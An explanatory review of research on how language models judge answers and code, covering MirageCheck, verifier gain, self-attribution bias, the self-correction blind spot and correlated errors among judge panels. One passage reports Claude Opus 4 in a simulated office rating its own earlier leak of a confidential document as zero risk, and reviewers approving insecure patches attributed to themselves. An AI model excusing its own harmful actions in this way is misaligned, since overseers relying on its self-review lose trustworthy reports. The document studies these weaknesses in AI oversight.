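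Some acceptances probably don't reflect any belief. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it about a conflicting answer to the same question. It accepted the conflicting answer too in 187 cases. On 68 questions where the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both 63 times. The odds ratios correct for this general leniency, but the 71.0 percent figure includes it.

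### Why looking again did not help

Hiding the proposed answer so that it can't mislead the critic often fails to prevent the same error. Jin and colleagues took answers known to be wrong and had the same model solve each question again without seeing the original answer. In 79.0 percent of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7 percent of the new answers kept the same error, 8.3 percent were correct, and 16.0 percent contained another error or remained unclear.

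A model that gets the same image and question again will often give the same answer, so agreement between two attempts is weak evidence that the answer is right. When Jin and colleagues accepted an answer whenever the model reached it again, they accepted about 90 percent of the wrong answers, more than with an ordinary check.

They also tested whether the critics were relying too little on the image, by replacing each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and question type. The critics still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4 percent of the right ones. This suggests that their use of the image barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though it does not prove that they ignored the image, because the similar image may have shown the same finding. Marking the relevant region on the image did not clearly help.

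A single relevant fact did help. For 40 images, Jin and colleagues asked whether a marked box lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. Without extra information, 48 percent of attempts produced a correct verdict. The share rose to 57 percent when the prompt included the coordinate that settles the question. It was 44 percent when the prompt included the other coordinate, which was accurate but could not contradict a wrong answer. The coordinates came from the dataset's annotations, so a model working alone would first have to extract the relevant one from the image.

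### A test that can contradict the answer

Jin and colleagues built a procedure called MirageCheck around this idea. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again in a fresh context, without seeing the accepted answer. This supplies a rival answer.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about something visible that would tell them apart.
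3. In the Measure step, a new call sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records what the image shows.
4. In the Bind step, another call receives this record and the two answers in random order. It picks the answer that the record supports, without knowing which one the model had accepted.

The original answer stays accepted only if the last step selects it. Suppose the original answer places a mass in the left lung and the rival places it in the right. The Contrast step might produce a question about which side of the chest the mass is on, and the Measure step would answer it without information about what depends on the result. The rival answer is not counted as a vote, so it can be useful even when it is wrong.

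The table compares MirageCheck with an ordinary check and with the best of the other methods, in which the model describes the image before it sees and judges the answer. The figures are averages over the six models. The share of right answers accepted can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 71% | 81% | 55% |
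| Description first, then judgement | 59% | 74% | 57% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 60% |

MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative's. The paper's averages by dataset give a larger reduction of 19.4 points, from 58.9 to 39.5 percent, although both sets of averages should cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. Both show an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

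Much of the reduction comes from rejecting more answers of every kind, including right ones. Balanced accuracy is therefore the fairer measure, and it rose by only about 5 points over the ordinary check. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, it did not rise and stayed close to chance.

Several controls still suggest that the improvement is real. On the PMC-VQA dataset, rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 55.3 percent. Rejecting answers whenever a second attempt disagreed raised it to 58.2 percent, and MirageCheck raised it to 64.2 percent. On another dataset, including the two competing answers in the Measure step's input increased false acceptance by 3.0 points, so hiding them seems to help.

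MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but the extra calls alone do not seem to explain its benefit. In a comparison on two datasets, a majority vote of nine ordinary checks accepted 76 percent of wrong answers, compared with 56 percent for MirageCheck. Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. MirageCheck also shows that a critic can sometimes detect errors made by the same model. In some cases, the model could extract the evidence against its own answer once the prompt asked for it separately.

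### Five rounds of feedback

A false acceptance does more harm when it guides the next attempt. Jin and colleagues ran a loop of up to five rounds in which a critic judged the current answer and the generator received the verdict and explanation before answering again. Of the answers that were initially wrong, 66.9 to 96.0 percent, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and had the critic's approval under ordinary checking. The loop corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

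Average accuracy fell from 41.2 percent before the loop to 38.6 percent after it, so the loop also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The wording of the prompt for a new attempt may have contributed, because it calls for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was.

With MirageCheck as the critic, accuracy ended at 41.3 percent, almost exactly where it had started. The share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once fell from 87.7 to 42.7 percent. The better critic prevented most of the damage but brought little net improvement, because rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. MedGemma was an exception, as its false acceptances became more common with MirageCheck on three of the five datasets.

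### Measuring what a check adds

The medical study compares critics on fixed answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues measured how much a check could improve a system's results in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. Their main comparison covers 21 models that had been through further training after learning from raw text. Their measure is verifier gain:

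verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain is the critic's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the critic accepts 90 percent of the right answers, or 63. If it also accepts half of the 30 wrong answers, 78 answers pass, so the precision is 80.8 percent and the gain is 10.8 points. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, 87 pass, the precision is 72.4 percent and the gain is only 2.4 points. If the critic accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gain is zero.

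The gain estimates how much a program would improve if it kept generating answers until the critic accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate on 144 solver-critic pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains matched the actual improvements better with ten attempts than with three.

But resampling can help only if the solver sometimes finds the right answer. If the model in the example gives the same wrong answers to the same 30 questions every time, resampling solves no additional questions, though the accepted answers are still more reliable than the full set.

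Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when critic and solver were different models from the same family, and largest when they came from different families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Across families, critics accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. This is consistent with shared errors, though critics may also trust a familiar style of reasoning.

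The grouping into families is imperfect. The models labelled DeepSeek are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning examples, so some cross-family pairs share an origin. This shared origin probably makes the difference between families look smaller than it is.

A more serious difficulty is that the gain depends on the solver as well as the critic. The critic that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones yields a gain of 10.8 points with a solver that is right 70 percent of the time, but only 2.2 points with one that is right 95 percent of the time, because few errors remain to remove. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, but when it checks other families, the solvers are often weaker. This difference may explain part of the advantage of cross-family checking for strong models. It does not explain why strong models accepted more of their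 own wrong solutions, though those solutions may also have been harder to judge.

### Models that have already checked themselves

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains of strong models: these models already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96 percent of solutions by Qwen3 models, 73 percent by the DeepSeek models, and only 1 to 2 percent by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The older models gained something from a separate self-check, while the newer ones gained almost nothing.

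Suppose a model makes 30 errors in its initial reasoning, then notices and corrects 15 of them before giving its final answers. It failed to notice the other 15, so a separate call to the same model may well accept nearly all of them, giving it a high false acceptance rate. That rate doesn't necessarily make the model a bad critic, since it had already corrected half of its errors. A critic that misses different errors could still catch some of the rest.

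The phrase count is only indirect evidence, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Comparing the same models before and after further training partly supports the explanation. The training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong solutions. They gained less from checking their own solutions and more from checking solutions from other model families. Training could have caused this pattern by adding self-checks or by making a model's solutions more uniform.

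Gains also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, without solving the puzzle. But checking who wrote a book requires the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that has learned the wrong name has no other way to catch the error.

### How this fits with weak self-preference

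The results may seem to conflict with those of Roytburg and colleagues, who found that much apparent self-preference disappears when the judge sees another model's wrong answer in place of its own. But the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose a scan shows fluid in the right lung and a critic wrongly takes it to be in the left:

- It accepts its own answer, "left lung".
- It accepts "left lung" from another model.
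- It rejects "both lungs" from a third model.

This critic judges an answer the same way whoever wrote it, so it has no preference for its own text. But it accepts its own error and only half of the other models' errors, and the medical study counts that difference as own-error acceptance. A control that used the same wrong answer from another author would show no difference.

The studies also posed the question differently. Roytburg and colleagues showed judges a wrong answer next to a better one, and the comparison may reveal a mistake that a critic would miss if it saw only the wrong answer. The medical critics judged one answer at a time, as a code reviewer usually does.

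Uncertainty may matter as much as false belief in explaining why a judge accepts its own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly a judge split its probability between two answers. On questions the judge had answered badly, the split was about as even whether the pair included its own answer or another model's, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two cases. An unsure judge may accept whatever looks plausible, as Phi-4 did when it approved both "yes" and "no".

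This account does not explain all of the remaining effect. Roytburg and colleagues still found some self-preference in larger models when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer. Those judges may have favoured their own wording or the reasoning that led them to the answer.

A critic with little preference for its own output can therefore still miss most of the generator's mistakes. Whether another model would do better depends on how much its errors overlap with the generator's.

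### From small open models to frontier models

The medical models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images are unusually difficult for them. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The 71.0 percent rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for the strongest current models or for other tasks.

The programming experiment by Pombal and colleagues used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these are no longer the latest. Its self-preference ratios are based on the share of failed tests that each judge wrongly marked as passed.

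| Judge | Own failed tests accepted | Unrelated models' failed tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5 caught nearly all the failures of unrelated models but missed more than a third of its own. To allow for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to accept its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to accept its own as Qwen3-235B's. But the two programs may have failed the same test for different reasons, so a misreading by GPT-5 could still explain the result.

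The published intervals for these figures are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the tests were independent. The benchmark has about 32 tests per programming problem, so one misread problem can produce dozens of accepted failures. GPT-5 failed 337 tests in total, which could come from little more than ten programs.

The effect also depends on the task. In medical conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 3.1 percent of its own failures and 3.3 percent of other models', while GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3 percent of its own and 5.4 percent of other models'. The standard was a majority vote of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results could miss errors that those models share.

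Better models can miss fewer errors in total even if they are worse at judging their own work than other models' work. GPT-5 wrongly accepted its own program on 128 of 5,685 tests (2.3 percent). Gemma-3-27B accepted 52.3 percent of its own failures, only slightly more than the 50.9 percent it accepted from unrelated models. But it failed so many tests that its wrong acceptances came to 16.3 percent of all tests.

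Newer models seem less likely to share the general tendency to accept too much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, concludes that verifier models tend to accept too much, but it also describes one that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), published in October, 19 models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote programs to check whether agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the model, these programs failed to accept 30 to 79 percent of valid solutions, but they accepted at most 21 percent of invalid ones.

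Writing a checking program is a different task from giving a verdict directly, and *VerifierBench* did not compare a model's own errors with those of other models. GPT-5's results on code show that this comparison is needed, because a critic can judge other models' work strictly and still miss its own mistakes.

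## Reviewing in the same conversation or in a fresh one

When a model writes and reviews code in the same conversation, the generator and critic share both their training and that conversation. The training includes whatever the model has learned wrongly, such as a false rule for leap years. The conversation includes the reasoning behind the code and a marker that attributes the code to the assistant rather than the user. Starting a new conversation leaves only the training shared. The medical critics in the previous section worked in a fresh context and still accepted their own errors too readily, so a shared conversation cannot explain that result, though it can add a bias of its own.

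A language model normally keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the whole transcript each time, split into user turns and assistant turns. A researcher can therefore put any text in an assistant turn, including text the model never wrote, and change who appears to have written an output while keeping its wording the same.

### One patch in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this to test ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated outputs in three formats:

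- **Baseline:** the output appears in a user turn of a new conversation.
- **Previous turn:** the output appears as the assistant's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the output and rates it within one response.

Self-attribution bias is how much more favourably a model rates an output when the output appears as the assistant's own work. It differs from self-preference because a judge that only favoured its own style would rate the same text equally in every format.

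In the main test, models wrote patches (changes to existing code) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Software tests then showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by AUROC, which is the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. So out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the judge misranked about 1 in a new conversation, and about 8 or 11 when the patch appeared as its own.

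The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. An equal increase for every patch would not have lowered it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. The unequal increase also narrows the gap between a better prompt and a worse one, because the worse prompt produces more failing patches. Suppose a judge rates working patches 8 and failing ones 3 in a new conversation, but 8.5 and 5 in the conversation that produced them. If 20 percent of prompt A's patches fail and 40 percent of prompt B's do, A's average rating is 1.0 point higher than B's in new conversations but only 0.7 higher in the original ones.

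Other tests showed larger effects. In one, a reviewer was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Such reversals were rare, but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. The bias appeared in every model, but not in every combination of model and task. The tasks were also much shorter than a typical session with a coding agent.

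### Stated and implied authorship

Telling a judge who wrote the output had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in new conversations and told the judge that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the assistant's turn.

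Labels can matter in other tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling research proposals as the judge's own or someone else's shifted the ratings, but the direction depended on the criterion and reversed for feasibility.

A label may also cancel a bias that the conversation creates. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's small model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Its first answer stayed visible in some runs and was replaced with "xx" in others. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. If the advice contained no information, Gemma never changed a visible answer.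 Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information.

The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent when the answer was hidden. This fits with the code experiment, where Khullar and colleagues tried their labels only in new conversations and found that "you wrote this" created little bias. The label in the latitude experiment, "another model wrote this", removed a bias that was already present. It is not known whether such a disclaimer would work for a long coding session.

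Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why stored examples flatter a self-reviewer

The bias was strongest when the judge had written the output itself. When the researchers placed one model's patch in another model's assistant turn, the ratings usually rose much less or not at all. Putting essays that the models had not written in the assistant's turn made three of the ten models more lenient on average and seven harsher. In simulated computer tasks, however, the ratings shifted even for actions that the judge had not taken.

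So a shared conversation biases the critic mainly when the critic is also the same model as the generator. The model probably responds to something familiar in its own text, though the experiment does not identify what. In these tests, either a new conversation or a different model would have removed most of the bias.

It also means that a common way of testing reviewers can mislead. Developers often have a stored collection of patches, written by people or other models, with a record of which ones work. Suppose a developer inserts each patch as the assistant's earlier turn, asks for a rating, and finds that failing patches score about 3 and working ones about 8. The developer then decides to approve everything above 5. In use, the model rates patches it has just written, and some failing ones score 6 or 7, so they are approved. The test used the same format but mostly didn't trigger the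 bias, because the model hadn't written the patches.

In the two self-attributed formats, Khullar and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.89 when a judge reviews its own patches, and 0.99 in both when it reviews another model's. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge throughout, but the chart shows GPT-5 judging its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 judging GPT-5's. If the chart is right, the two cases differ in which model was the judge, as well as in whether it was reviewing its own patches. This problem does not affect the fall from the 0.99 baseline, and the wider comparisons between models also show bias concentrated on a judge's own work.

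A sound test therefore requires generating new outputs with the model, reviewing them in the format the product will use, and checking the verdicts against ground truth. This takes more work than reusing a stored collection. Follow-up questions in the same conversation are also attractive because the program can reuse computation from earlier turns.

### The self-correction blind spot

A related experiment tested whether models correct an error without being asked to look for one. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models a question together with a wrong answer or faulty solution. In one condition, the error was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other, the same error was at the start of the model's own response, and the model continued from there. Tsui counted how often the models reached the right answer.

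| Task | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The self-correction blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error moves into the model's own turn:

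blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For school mathematics, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3 ÷ 88.1, or 79 percent. The average across all the models and tasks was 64.5 percent. The models corrected many of these errors when the errors came from the user, so they had the knowledge to correct them.

Adding the word "Wait" recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers without corrections. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot.

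This is consistent with the finding that extra reasoning failed to remove self-attribution bias. Tsui measured whether a model corrects an error while it is still working on the answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge a finished patch. A model that has already corrected its easier mistakes may be left with those it cannot detect.

Tsui also measured how the position of the error changes a model's internal activity, averaged over many examples. Subtracting this average change while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own turn raised accuracy in school mathematics from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the model's representation of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects the error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also argues that the role is the main cause and that "Wait" is incidental. If so, moving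 the text into a user turn should work more reliably than prompting the model to think again.

The 64.5 percent figure doesn't measure how often a reviewer misses its own bugs, because the models had not made these errors themselves and nobody asked them to check anything. A model also has more reason to comment on a wrong answer in a user's message than on one in its own response, where it can simply stop. An explicit request to check seems to help. In a simple test about even numbers by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed a wrong answer shown in its own turn 74.5 percent of the time when given the chance.

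### What a new conversation changes

A fresh conversation removes both the cue that the critic wrote the output and the reasoning that made the output seem right. It also removes irrelevant material, such as the many failed attempts that a long coding session may contain. Anthropic warns that Claude's performance declines as a conversation fills up.

The practical gain may be modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had the same model review them. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

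| Review | Errors found | Reports that were real errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, output only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, output and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original one, but not reliably better than a first review there. The first version of the paper claimed both advantages, but Song withdrew the second claim after finding that it depended on one run. Song also excluded another run because its records could not be verified. The reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and those in new conversations were in English, but the scoring program compared all of them with Korean descriptions of the errors.

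Using planted errors may also understate the benefit of a fresh context. If self-attribution bias mostly makes a model lenient toward text it wrote itself, errors added afterwards should trigger less of it. Song's experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much a fresh context helps with mistakes the model makes on its own.

In Tsui's data on natural mistakes, changing the apparent author led three small models to correct only a small part of their own errors. The models had made these errors in mathematics and factual questions and left them uncorrected. When Tsui presented the errors as part of a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. Without the hardest mathematics problems, the figure for mathematical reasoning rose to between 10.5 and 12.5 percent. A critic might notice more errors than it can correct, and stronger models might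 do better.

A fresh context also leaves the model's tastes in place, though these do not always produce a visible bias. In a post on *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues report that judges in new conversations were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. This result is an average over ratings, so it can hide false acceptances. Even an AUROC of 0.99 means only that failing patches nearly always score below working ones. If failing patches score 7 and working ones score 9, a program that approves everything above 6 will accept both.

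The new critic may also lack information it needs. Without the user's requirements, it cannot tell whether working code does what the user wanted. In Song's experiment, including the original request did not improve the reviews, but a reader could find most of the planted errors without it. Anthropic recommends giving the reviewer the plan and stating what counts as a finding, because a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

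A new conversation also doesn't correct errors the model has learned. The model with the false leap-year rule would approve its own function again, unless a test for the year 1900 or a review by another model that has learned the correct rule exposed the error.

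## How independent a different model's errors are

Teams that choose another developer's model as critic usually assume that the two models' errors are independent, meaning that one model's failure on an item doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. Engineers made the same assumption decades ago about N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the versions vote on each result.

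### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

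Six of the versions never failed, and the least reliable failed on less than 1 percent of the cases. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed.

Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. Several programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several mistakes that others had made.

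Critics objected that students are not professionals. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, also cautions that the launch program may be close to a worst case because it combines many conditions with "or". An error in one condition shows only when all the others are false, so unrelated errors can surface on the same inputs. In two later experiments that Bishop reviews, three versions voting together failed on average about 4 times less often than a single version in one and about 13 times less often in the other. Separate development helped, though shared faults limited the gains.

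### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on x. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

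P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If errors were independent, the probability of a joint failure would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose programs fail with probability 0.1 on half the items and 0.5 on the other half. The average is 0.3, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of items. The true figure is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², or 13 percent. The extra 4 points are the variance in failure probability across items.

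Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if one method tends to succeed where the other fails. In the example, a second program with the opposite pattern fails with probability 0.5 on the first half of the items and 0.1 on the second. The two programs then fail together on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent of items, fewer than if their failures were independent.

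| Second program | Items on which both fail | Share of the first program's failures |
|---|---|---|
| The same program again | 30% | 100% |
| Written separately, same pattern of difficulty | 13% | 43% |
| Failing independently | 9% | 30% |
| Written separately, opposite pattern | 5% | 17% |

The same reasoning applies to a generator and its critic, with models in place of programs. Developers who work separately can still produce models that tend to fail on the same questions, especially if they train on much the same text. The critic would then miss more of the generator's errors than its own accuracy suggests, but fewer than the generator would miss if it checked itself. The critic would do better than independence only if it were more accurate on the questions the generator tends to get wrong than on other questions.

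However, the last column does not predict the false acceptance rate. A critic that would also get the question wrong can still reject the generator's answer if its own wrong answer would be different. Unlike these programs, a critic also reads the generator's answer, which can mislead or help it.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests show how often two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would give 33 percent. On the second, where most questions have nine wrong options, they chose the same one 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

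Random choice is a low baseline for comparing two models' errors, because some wrong options look right to almost anyone. But a critic that picks the same wrong option as the generator will accept the generator's answer, whatever the reason.

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy made a larger difference. On the first leaderboard, the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues predicts 62 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from the same company. It predicts 74 percent for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. This may be partly because the questions that strong models still get wrong are more often misleading or have mistakes in the answer key.

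Models from different companies can also behave alike. When a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.9 percent of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

The researchers also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for other models. The error in the resulting accuracy score has two parts:

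judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer − share that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong

The first part raised the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially models related to it, and the second lowered the scores of stronger models. A team that scores a new generator with an older model from another company could therefore underestimate its progress.

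Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern when judges marked written answers. They first measured how similar two models are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1 percent, so they would agree on about 65 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

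Nine judge models then marked written answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after an adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

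Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared false beliefs could also explain it. The study also shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though each was compared only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

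### How many judges a panel is worth

If judges share errors, adding one to a panel adds less than a full vote of information. A formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of judges. Let k be the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. Correlation multiplies the variance of the panel's average vote by 1 + (k − 1)r, so the panel is as precise as this many independent judges:

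effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors were among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from their majority label. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 judges with independent errors.

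Two judges with the same correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2 ÷ 1.391 = 1.44 independent judges. Adding more such judges could never raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Open-ended review may have similar limits. In a code review experiment reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), adding a third model raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 points.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs, barely more than the best single judge (71.8 percent). Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked, since the judges were wrong on 9.1 percent of the pairs where all nine agreed.

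People seemed more independent. Human panels on this and two related datasets had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers, so they had one more member than the model panel. The comparison also favours people because their majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make does not count as an error, while a reading that models share and most people reject counts as an error for every model that gives it.

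The effective number describes the precision of an average, not how many errors a second judge would catch. For that, let q be the error rate of two equally accurate judges:

P(second judge wrong, given that the first is wrong) = q + r × (1 − q)

The nine judges were wrong on about 32 percent of the pairs. With r at 0.391, a typical second judge is wrong on 59 percent of the pairs that the first gets wrong (0.32 + 0.391 × 0.68). It therefore gets about four in ten of those pairs right, while an independent judge would get nearly seven in ten right.

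### Stronger judges and closer agreement

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the same formula to judges that choose the better of two answers. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones.

Stronger models made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. With an error rate of 8 percent, the formula above implies that a second model would be wrong on about 60 percent of the first one's errors, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent. The share was almost the same for the less accurate judges in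 the other study.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. On a second dataset, about safety, the three models agreed with the label only 71 percent of the time, and their disagreements with it were correlated at 0.60. The models may share a view of safety that differs from the annotators'.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one gave much more independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but a weak critic can still reject many good answers. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six stronger ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the open models were wrong about a third of the time, and the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

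Ignoring the shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs from one category of questions. In 28 percent of the draws, the difference was statistically significant when each vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair did. A team that uses several judges to compare two prompts should therefore treat each essay, rather than each vote, as one observation.

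### The developer's name as a guide

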